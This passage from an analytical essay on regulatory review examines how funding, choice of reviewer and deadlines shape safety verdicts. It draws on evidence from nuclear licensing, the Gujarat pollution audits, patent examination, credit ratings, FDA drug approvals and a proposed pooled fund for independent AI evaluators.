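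Much depends on what officials ask of the reviewer. A mandate to weigh benefits might lead the cable car's reviewer to work weekends before the ski season, or to drop a test that could not affect the verdict, but it would not change how much the cabin swings. The ADVANCE Act keeps to this distinction between how a reviewer works and what the reviewer finds. The relevant clause, which Devanney reprints in *The NRC's Mission Statement*, requires the NRC to remain consistent with older laws, including the duty to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Nothing in it requires the agency to approve a particular reactor.

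Executive Order 14300 is less clear. Its 18-month limit applies to a "final decision", which could be a refusal, and it calls for maintaining the country's reputation for nuclear safety. But it also requires that a reasonably diligent applicant be able to get through the process "successfully" in the time allowed, even though a diligent applicant may still have an unsafe design. In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, Lyman (2026) accused the NRC of following "marching orders" from the administration when it issued the permit for four reactors in Texas ahead of schedule. But an efficient reviewer would also finish early, so the timing does not prove that anyone dictated the decision.

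### How evidence could test the argument

If reviewers are too cautious, hurrying them should lead them to accept more safety claims without a matching rise in accidents, recalls or other signs of false acceptance. People who want reviewers insulated from pressure expect some of the extra acceptances to be false.

If reviewers are cautious because they fear blame, a well-publicised accident should also make them stricter, even with unrelated products. News of benefits lost through delay should affect them much less. Reviewers who get credit for sound approvals as well as blame for bad ones should decide faster with no loss of safety.

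For nuclear power, the argument predicts that faster and cheaper licensing will lead to working reactors. If Lyman is right about capital and management, many of the new permits will go unused, as most of the licences issued between 2012 and 2018 did. Lyman made a much bolder prediction in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Executive Orders Undercut Nuclear Regulatory Commission Authority to Protect Public Safety* (2025), where he warned that the administration was "virtually guaranteeing" a serious accident or other release of radiation. A few years without either would not refute him, because serious nuclear accidents are rare even under poor regulation and the newly permitted reactors have yet to run.

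## Does it matter who pays the reviewer?

Supporters of insulation expect an applicant's money to make reviewers more lenient. The best tests come from pollution audits, patents and finance, but they are hard to compare because "paid by industry" covers very different arrangements. A nuclear regulator that bills an applicant and an accountant who hopes to keep a client both take industry's money, but the accountant has far more to lose by giving an unwelcome verdict.

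### Four questions to ask about a payment

It helps to ask who pays, who picks the reviewer, whether payment depends on the verdict, and whether the payer can go to another reviewer.

There are at least three ways to pay for the cable car's review. The government could charge every cable car company a levy and use the money to employ inspectors. A state inspectorate could bill the applicant for each hour it spends on the case. Or the applicant could hire any qualified inspector it likes.

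| | Compulsory levy | Regulator's hourly fee | Freely chosen auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Every company in the industry | The applicant | The applicant |
| Who picks the reviewer? | The public body | The law | The applicant |
| Does payment depend on the verdict? | No | No, but it grows with the length of the review | Rarely in the contract, but future work may |
| Can the payer go elsewhere? | No | Usually not | Yes |

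A company may pay its inspector the same $20,000 for a rejection as for an acceptance. But if the inspector expects ten more years of work from a satisfied client, a rejection could cost the inspector $200,000 in future fees.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid.

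Since 1996 the state's high court had required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of its pipes and chimneys. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

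The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, instead of a fee from the plant.
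- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent back-checkers to plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of their readings just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. A figure slightly under the limit was presumably the least likely to attract attention.

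Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

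About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to 1.5 times the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference in average pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

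The back-checks make this much stronger evidence than a comparison of approval rates, because they show that many of the old system's favourable reports were false and that the hired auditors were not simply less strict. Duflo and colleagues also roughly estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

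The experiment cannot isolate the effect of who pays. The new system changed the source of the money, the size of the fee, the choice of auditor and the amount of checking together, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. There is suggestive evidence about two of the parts, though neither comparison was randomised. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at other such plants. There is no similar evidence about the random assignment or the pool.

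The researchers doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it to the plant. Auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win customers if they were not assigned to plants.

Two differences matter for anyone who wants to copy the scheme for safety cases. The plants did not pay into the pool, so the experiment did not test a levy. A second engineer could also check whether the auditor had told the truth by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can check in that way whether a reactor will melt down less than once in 100,000 years.

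### When approvals bring in the money

Much of the US Patent and Trademark Office's income has depended on its decisions, even though a company seeking an American patent cannot choose its examiner or apply to a rival office.

Since 1991 the office has been funded almost entirely by fees. In 2011 it spent about $3,600 examining an average application, for which a large company paid $1,090. The office made up the loss with fees it collected only on patents it granted. These were $1,510 when the patent was issued and up to $7,570 in renewal fees over the next eleven and a half years. The office therefore lost about $2,500 if it rejected a large company's application, but eventually made a net gain of about $6,500 if it granted a patent that the company kept renewing.

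Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, tested whether this influenced what the office granted. They compared patents that bring in more money with patents that bring in less, because a change in the overall grant rate after 1991 could have reflected a change in the quality of applications. Small firms and individuals pay half the standard fees. Owners also renew some kinds of patent more often, with first renewal rates ranging from about 62% for amusement devices to 94% for semiconductors. If the office was responding to money, its grant rate should have risen after 1991 for the more lucrative kinds of patent relative to the others.

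It did, in records from 1983 to 2010. The change in the grant rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for the quarter of technologies with the highest renewal rates than for the quarter with the lowest, and 6.4 points higher for large companies than for small applicants. The office granted about 70% of the applications it disposed of over the period.

The gap opened only some years after 1991. It was widest when the office was short of money and smaller in the years when Congress took part of the fees for other purposes. The office seems to have leaned towards the patents that funded it because it wanted enough money to do its job. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that it was not trying to enlarge its budget for its own sake. This motive is less sinister than greed but more worrying for regulators, because it applies to honest ones. It also suggests funding the agency properly as a remedy.

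The study has a weakness that the Gujarat experiment avoids. It measures how grant rates for different kinds of patent changed relative to one another, which leaves open the possibility that the office was correcting earlier false rejections. The authors found no sign that the gap began to open before 1991, and they ruled out several other explanations, such as a change in who applied. But something else that favoured large companies from the mid-1990s could explain part of the gap. In a 2015 follow-up, Frakes and Wasserman concluded more directly that the office grants too many patents.

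In later testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wasserman proposed that the office stop charging a fee for issuing patents. Owners would still pay to renew their patents, because renewal fees encourage them to give up patents they no longer need, but those fees would no longer fund the office. A safety regulator could apply the same principle by charging for reviews but not for approvals.

### Credit ratings and the payer who can leave

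Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Investors relied on the grades. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that if one agency wouldn't give a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another that would. When the American housing market collapsed, the value of many securities with top grades collapsed too.

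The bank paid the rating agency, chose which one to use and could switch to another. An agency commonly earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating, so its pay also depended on the rating it gave. In 2008 New York's attorney general made the agencies agree to charge upfront, which weakened the link between pay and rating but still let banks choose their agency.

Letting a company choose its reviewer can produce false acceptances even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose the cable car company consults three inspectors, each with a 20% chance of missing the flaw in its safety case, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the company can submit a favourable report and withhold the others, it has more than doubled its chance of a false acceptance without putting pressure on anyone. Requiring the company to disclose every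 inspector it consulted would remove much of this advantage.

There is also evidence that the agencies themselves favored paying clients. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored complex securities after they were sold judged them more accurately than the team that rated them for paying clients, and the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more of the issuer's business at stake.

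Incentives were only part of the problem. Agencies also misjudged how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and an agency with no commercial interest could have made the same mistake. Having only a few large agencies did not protect investors either. In principle, a dominant agency has a valuable reputation to guard and can afford to lose a client, but Duflo and colleagues take the American record to suggest that these advantages are not enough without public oversight.

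Public regulators also differ in strictness, which gives companies a reason to seek out the more lenient ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* studies American state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule, so the banks could not choose their examiner. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. More banks failed in states where supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. Lenient supervision may have contributed to the failures, though a weak local economy might have caused both the leniency and the failures.

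The study does not test the effect of fees, but a bank able to choose its regulator would have known which one was more lenient. This is consistent with Kwak's example of banks drawn to a lax regulator.

### How fee recovery works

Many safety regulators charge the companies they regulate for the cost of regulating them, a practice called fee recovery. The NRC does this under two parts of its rules. Part 170 covers fees for particular services. An applicant pays for the hours staff spend on its application, at a standard rate that was a little over $300 an hour in 2025. The ADVANCE Act more than halved that rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors. Under Part 171, licence holders pay annual fees whether or not they have an application under review. They include reactor owners, as well as hospitals and manufacturers that use radioactive material.

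Congress sets the NRC's budget each year and pays for certain activities from taxes. The agency must recover roughly all of the rest through fees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it must recover $800 million. If hourly service fees bring in $200 million, annual fees have to supply the other $600 million. If a slow review then adds $10 million in hourly fees, annual fees fall to $590 million, and the agency still collects $800 million.

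President Trump's complaint that the NRC earns more from longer reviews is only partly right. The applicant pays more for a longer review, but most of the benefit goes to other licence holders. A heavy workload may still help the agency justify a bigger budget the following year. An official who bills by the hour also has less reason to hurry than one who works for a fixed price.

Just as the patent office collects renewal fees only on patents it grants, the NRC collects annual fees only from reactors it approves, and their owners pay for decades. But each patent brought the patent office additional money, whereas a new reactor mostly spreads an existing bill among more payers, so the NRC has a weaker incentive to approve. It still has some incentive, because existing licence holders would like more companies to share the bill and can press Congress about it. In 2019 Congress also limited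 the annual fee for each operating reactor, so if many reactors close, the NRC cannot charge the remaining ones whatever it needs. It must spend less or ask Congress for tax money.

Fees also pay for work that no applicant requested, so a hospital that uses radioactive material may help pay for new reactor rules. In a September 2026 letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC about the cost of the 27 sets of rule changes it was making under Executive Order 14300. They also asked how much it would recover through each kind of fee and how this would affect the annual fees of medical and other users of radioactive material.

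Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers nearly all its costs from the industry. It charges operators of licensed sites for inspecting and assessing them, and charges companies that ask it to assess a new reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. A company that abandons such an assessment cannot find another British regulator to license the reactor. The industry is small and a few organisations pay much of the bill, so a single cancelled project can leave specialists without paid work.

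The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a more mixed income. Manufacturers and other companies pay it fees and charges, and the EU budget helps to pay for tasks such as writing rules. The agency charges flat rates for some certification work and hourly rates for other work. A flat fee reverses the NRC's incentive, because the agency cannot bill the applicant for extra hours of scrutiny. An overstretched agency might then be tempted to stop asking questions. An hourly fee gives the applicant, rather than the agency, a financial reason to want a shorter review.

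In all three systems, the applicant cannot choose its reviewer and must pay for the review even if the application is rejected. It therefore has much less influence over the verdict than a Gujarati plant or a mortgage bank had. The applicant's main threat is to withdraw, which matters most to a regulator that has hired staff for that one project. Even then, the regulator can keep those staff busy by continuing the review, without accepting the safety case.

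The industry as a whole has more influence. It can complain to the legislature about the regulator's fees, and the regulator's income may shrink if too few companies want to build. The patent study suggests that agencies in financial trouble deserve the most concern. A reserve fund, or tax money that covers a sudden fall in fees, would offer more protection than a ban on industry payments that left the regulator short of money. But a legislature that wants faster approvals can threaten to cut tax funding.

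### A common pool for AI evaluators

Developers of advanced AI still largely choose which outside evaluators examine their systems, and often pay them. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed instead a compulsory pool to fund independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Earlier that year, Brundage and colleagues had called for other ways to pay auditors, and the pool is one of the more detailed responses.

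The proposal would legally require AI companies to pay in advance, with fees based on the size and complexity of the evaluations they need. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would have a role in running it.

Evaluators would compete for work by submitting test plans. The administrator would first discard plans that fell short on expertise or security, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not pick a replacement.

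Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, such as handing over the evidence. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because paying for failures would reward false rejections. The fund would also set aside money to repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat. These repeats are the plan's closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks.

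Parts of the plan already exist elsewhere. American law makes public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, but the companies still hire the auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can go further by appointing a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, although it sometimes lets the firm make the appointment. Meta set up a trust, initially with $130 million, to pay for the board that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, so Meta cannot easily dismiss a member over a ruling, but the board still relies on Meta to replenish the trust. Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory payments to avoid that kind of dependence.

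Only legislation can compel developers to use evaluators, and a law that recognises evaluators may not bring them any work. California's law of September 2026, for example, sets up a way to designate IVOs but does not require any developer to use one.

A pool would also make evaluators dependent on its administrator. If the administrator controls most of the paid work, evaluators will want to please it, and a government that gained influence over it could bias many evaluations at once. That government might favour speed under one president and refusal under another. When companies choose their own evaluators, the evaluators at least have different clients. Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns the work, and yearly independent audits of the fund. They acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial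 ones, and leave the question for further research.

The small number of payers is another difficulty. A levy on thousands of listed companies can survive the loss of any one of them, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. If five paid equally and one moved abroad or went bankrupt, the pool would lose a fifth of its income. The proposal includes a reserve and would eventually extend the levy to companies that use AI systems built by others. This would add payers, but many of them would have little influence over how those systems are made.

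Assigned reviewers may also know less about the companies they review. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so it may be better to assign auditors for several years than to change them annually. An AI evaluator also has to learn a developer's systems, and few people may be able to do the work. Longer assignments would preserve evaluators' knowledge but also give them more time to absorb the developer's outlook, the danger Kwak described. The developer may also still control what an evaluator sees, even if it cannot choose the evaluator.

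The accuracy check is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to reproduce. An evaluator who earns a fixed fee and whom the company cannot dismiss is free to be honest, but can also be lazy. In Gujarat, a second measurement could expose dishonesty or laziness. Kalkar and colleagues concede that some questions evaluators will face do not yet have reliable methods, and they want evaluators to disclose when this is the case. Without a reliable method, repeating the evaluation may show only that two evaluators disagree.

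## Do deadlines lead reviewers to accept weaker cases?

Deadlines can put pressure even on reviewers with fixed fees and secure jobs. Many deadlines, like the NRC's new 18-month limit, require a decision but not a particular outcome, though they may still affect what reviewers decide. The best evidence comes from drug and patent reviews, which have large numbers of past decisions and some way of telling which ones turned out badly.

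### When time runs out

Suppose the cable car's reviewer has ten weeks to examine the safety case, and notices in week nine that the company never tested the cabin above 45 km/h. New tests would take a month. The reviewer could keep quiet about the gap, approve the cable car on condition that the company runs the tests during the first season, or insist on the tests and miss the deadline. With conditional approval, passengers would ride before the results were known. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the outcome would depend on what the rules prescribe for an unfinished review.

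If a review is unfinished at the deadline, the default can be approval, rejection or an extension. In an invented example, a regulator must review 100 systems, 10 of them unsafe, and reaches the right answer whenever it finishes a review. A ten-week deadline leaves 20 reviews unfinished, 16 of safe systems and 4 of unsafe ones. An eight-week deadline leaves 30 unfinished, 25 of safe systems and 5 of unsafe ones.

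| Default | Ten-week deadline | Eight-week deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 4 unsafe systems accepted | 5 unsafe systems accepted |
| Rejection | 16 safe systems rejected | 25 safe systems rejected |
| Extension | 16 safe systems delayed | 25 safe systems delayed |

If the default is approval, losing two weeks of review lets through one more unsafe system. Changing the default from rejection to approval lets through four more, even with the full ten weeks. These totals depend on the numbers chosen, and a very short deadline does harm under any rule. But the length of the deadline only affects how many reviews end early, while the default determines whether those reviews risk accepting unsafe systems or rejecting safe ones. If unfinished cases fail, even a one-day deadline produces no false acceptances, though very few cable cars would be approved.

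If an application is approved automatically when the deadline passes without a decision, a company with a weak case can answer questions slowly and wait. Automatic rejection instead gives the company a strong reason to send the missing tests at once.

All this assumes that reviewers are willing to miss a deadline, but often they aren't, because missing it embarrasses their agency or costs it money. They hurry to decide, and in practice the default becomes whichever answer takes the least work and causes the least trouble.

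### Patent examiners with half the time

Approving a patent application takes less work than refusing it, because American law presumes that the application is valid and an examiner must grant the patent unless they can write down a proper reason for refusing. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used an oddity in the patent office's staffing rules to study what happens when examiners have less time.

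With each promotion, the patent office cuts the time it allows an examiner per application by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7, which is fairly junior, and 23.4 hours at GS-14. The study followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. It compared examiners with their own earlier records, so the results do not simply reflect lenient people getting promoted. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so better inventions are unlikely to explain why senior examiners grant more.

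Examiners granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications at GS-14 than at GS-7, compared with an average grant rate of 68%. The increase is about 10 points after adjusting for years of experience, which is still large. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections. These rejections are especially laborious because the examiner may have to combine several older documents to show that a skilled person would have thought of the idea.

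The extra patents seem to have been weaker. The European and Japanese patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application, and they were less likely to accept inventions that American examiners had approved after a promotion that cut their review time. Foreign offices also make mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence of false acceptance, but it is stronger evidence than a higher grant rate alone.

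Having less time appears to lead examiners to grant more, even when supervision stays the same. Promotion to the top grades both reduces examiners' time and lets them sign off their own decisions, so they might grant more simply because nobody checks them. But the grant rate also rose at the lower promotions, which give examiners less time without relaxing supervision.

Safety reviewers usually work under the opposite burden of proof, so a shorter deadline could lead them to refuse more often. Drug reviewers are closer to safety reviewers in this respect, but the evidence about them is more contested.

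### The bargain over drug reviews

By the early 1990s, drug companies and patients' groups had complained for years that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to decide nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. After 1997, the twelve-month deadline was shortened to ten.

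The FDA does not have to approve or reject a drug when the deadline passes, and can continue the review. But the agency stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees, and the staff they paid for, if it missed its targets. Once a drug was late, it could no longer count towards the year's target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry its review.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the new law had a large effect on when drugs were approved. Under the law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law there was no peak at six months. For other drugs, the approval rate peaked in month twelve under the original deadline and in month ten once the deadline moved.

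### The dispute over safety

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether drugs approved in the rush before a deadline were less safe than others. They counted drugs that later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, a prominent label warning about a serious danger. They reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline had one of these problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

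The FDA replied that the data contained errors, and Carpenter published a correction within months. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too.

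The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5 to 3. The new percentages correspond to only roughly 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others. If four of those 13 had been counted by mistake, the correct rate would be about 10% instead of 15%.

The 2012 follow-up examined 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 32.

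The drugs that took until the deadline may have been harder to judge. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues compared them with drugs that had taken a similar time to approve before deadlines existed, and the result supported their main finding. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalysed the question with what they considered a clean data set and obvious missing factors added, and found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 figures, so the critics had a stake in the answer, as did Carpenter by then. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, but it is still unsettled whether they made the approved drugs less safe, because reclassifying a few drugs can change the result.

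Both of Carpenter's studies also looked only at drugs the FDA had approved, so they cannot show that a deadline ever turned a refusal into an approval. Deadlines may have done subtler harm. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. The label sets out who should take the drug, at what dose and with what warnings, so a reviewer may correctly approve a drug and still accept an unsafe claim about how to use it.

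### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when they have no legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that December accounted for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% in a combined sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. The most likely explanation is that reviewers wanted to finish pending work before these dates.

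Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. Popular drugs get more reports however safe they are, but the American result held after adjusting for how widely each drug was used. Companies did not seem to be timing their worst applications for the holidays either. American drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse reports than others, and the excess appeared only among drugs actually approved that month.

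Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a hurried regulator might approve rather than reject. Agencies like to publicise how many drugs they approve, and a rejection causes trouble sooner than a false acceptance does. This conflicts with the argument that blame makes reviewers too cautious. On this account, a reviewer with many pending applications in late December finds it easier to approve, even though the law allows refusal when the evidence is inadequate. However, the researchers could not see the dates of rejections, and rejections may surge in December too.

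Their lowest estimate is that hasty review causes 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They start with 77 December drugs, each with 1,200 adverse reports, add 20% to the number of reports, and assume that 7.6% of the extra reports are deaths. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as many as 9,000. Even the lowest estimate counts every extra reported death as caused by hasty review, which such reports cannot establish. The calculation also leaves out the patients whom the drugs helped.

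### Conditions instead of answers

A regulator can also approve a drug on time and ask for the missing evidence later. The FDA required at least one follow-up study for 97 of 110 new drugs and biological medicines it approved between 2009 and 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if trials show that it improves an indirect sign of health, such as tumour size. The company must then run another trial to find out whether patients benefit. For aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, the FDA allowed nine years for that trial, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*.

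Such a condition reverses the pre-approval default, under which missing evidence keeps a drug off the market. The drug can now stay on sale while the evidence is pending, so the company has less reason to hurry. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, a study of drugs approved in 2020, questions how far the FDA can make companies finish on time. Withdrawing approval automatically on a fixed date if the evidence was still missing would restore the original default, but patients might lose a useful drug because its trial was slow.

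*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that the FDA takes later safety action more often on drugs approved through expedited routes, including accelerated approval, than on those approved through the standard route. These actions can be as mild as an added warning. More than 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, and people with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would not. The difference suggests that regulators have more left to learn about expedited drugs when they approve them, but it does not show that the approvals were wrong.

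### Shortening the wait without cutting the work

One argument for deadlines is that reviews used to take much longer. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the median FDA review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law, 12.9 months in the two decades after it, and 9.9 months in the following decade. Patients who needed an effective new drug could get it more than a year sooner. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that obstacles to approval also discourage companies from developing drugs. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

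Reviews got faster partly because the FDA hired more people. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, with industry fees paying for part of the growth. Doubling the staff can halve the queue without reviewers spending less time on each application.

A long review can consist mostly of waiting. A patent application may take several years to get a final decision, but an examiner spends only 19 hours on it on average. A deadline could cut a year from the wait without reducing those 19 hours. The promotions that Frakes and Wasserman studied instead cut the working hours without shortening the queue. A legislature that wants faster decisions without rushed reviews should limit the waiting time and pay for enough staff to protect the working time.

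If regulators are too cautious, rushed approvals could save lives even if they caused more adverse effects. Cohen and colleagues concede this but point out that it would justify a lower standard for every drug, not just for those under review right before Christmas.

### National priority vouchers

Under then-commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA recently piloted national priority vouchers, which promised much faster reviews, in one to two months. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, explains that each voucher covered a single product that matched one of five national priorities. Companies could submit their applications in parts and had more frequent contact with the FDA, and a council of specialists from different fields took part in the review.

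Some of these measures could shorten the wait without cutting scrutiny. A reviewer who starts reading the early parts of an application before the last ones arrive gets more working time than the official timetable suggests. But Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts also questioned how the agency chose the winners. A company could win faster review partly because its product suited the government's priorities, which has no bearing on whether the drug is safe.

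The agency awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026. In November the trade press reported that the agency had quietly shelved the programme, although the health department said the pilot was continuing.

The vouchers are too few and too recent to show whether the faster reviews were worse. At the rates in Carpenter's corrected figures, 22 ordinary drugs would have about one serious safety problem between them, and 22 rushed drugs about three. Chance could easily produce either number, and some problems take years to appear. The agency also chose these drugs for special treatment, so other drugs approved at the same time would make a poor comparison.

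### Telling speed from haste

Better records would help to separate the two effects. If deadlines remove scrutiny, reviewers should spend fewer hours on each application, ask fewer questions and approve a larger share wherever approval is the easier answer. If deadlines only remove idle time, all three measures should stay about the same. Testing this requires the dates of both rejections and approvals, and a log of the hours that staff worked. Some of this evidence may be getting harder to obtain. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that the FDA seemed to have stopped publishing the letters in which it tells companies why it has not approved a drug.

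An experiment would be more convincing. A regulator could randomly pick half of the reviews nearing their deadline, give them another month, and compare their verdicts and labels with those of the other half. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" that could serve a similar purpose, where drugs approved during a busy period would wait for one more check before going on sale. If the regulator also rechecked a random sample of approvals from a quiet period, it could see whether reviewers had made more mistakes during the busy period.

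## Blame for accidents, blame for delay and appeals to national competition

A deadline makes it personally riskier for a reviewer to reject a safety claim, and angry patients or a hostile minister can do the same. Accepting the claim is also risky, because an accident could lead to an inquiry. A simple model shows how fears of these outcomes together affect the reviewer's decision.

### A reviewer's threshold

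Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's judgement, that the safety claim is false. Let a be what a false acceptance would cost the reviewer personally, in reputation, career and conscience, and let d be what a false rejection would cost. Accepting has an expected cost of p × a, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × d. Accepting is cheaper for the reviewer when

p < d / (a + d).

If a is 99 and d is 1, the threshold is 1%. Suppose the cable car's reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the cabin will hit a tower. The expected blame is 4.95 for accepting and 0.95 for rejecting, so the reviewer rejects. Then the company finds a sympathetic newspaper, and d rises to 11. The threshold is now 11/110, or 10%. The expected blame for accepting is still 4.95, but for rejecting it is now 10.45, so the reviewer accepts even though nobody has run a new test.

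If a false acceptance does society a harm of A and a false rejection a harm of D, society does best when reviewers reject systems whose chance of being unsafe is above D/(A + D). With A at 19 and D at 1, this threshold is 5%. The reviewer who began at 1% was therefore wrongly rejecting systems with a 1% to 5% chance of being unsafe. Raising d to about 5.2 would have corrected this. Raising it to 11 makes the reviewer wrongly accept systems with a 5% to 10% chance of being unsafe. If cases fall evenly across this range, the new mistakes do about one and a half times as much harm as the old ones did.

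A reviewer who started at a threshold of 5% already matched society's, so any rise in d makes that reviewer's verdicts worse. A reviewer who started at 10% would judge better with more fear of accidents, which raises a. Whether pressure improves or worsens verdicts therefore depends on the reviewer's starting threshold, and an applicant has no reason to stop pushing once the reviewer reaches society's threshold.

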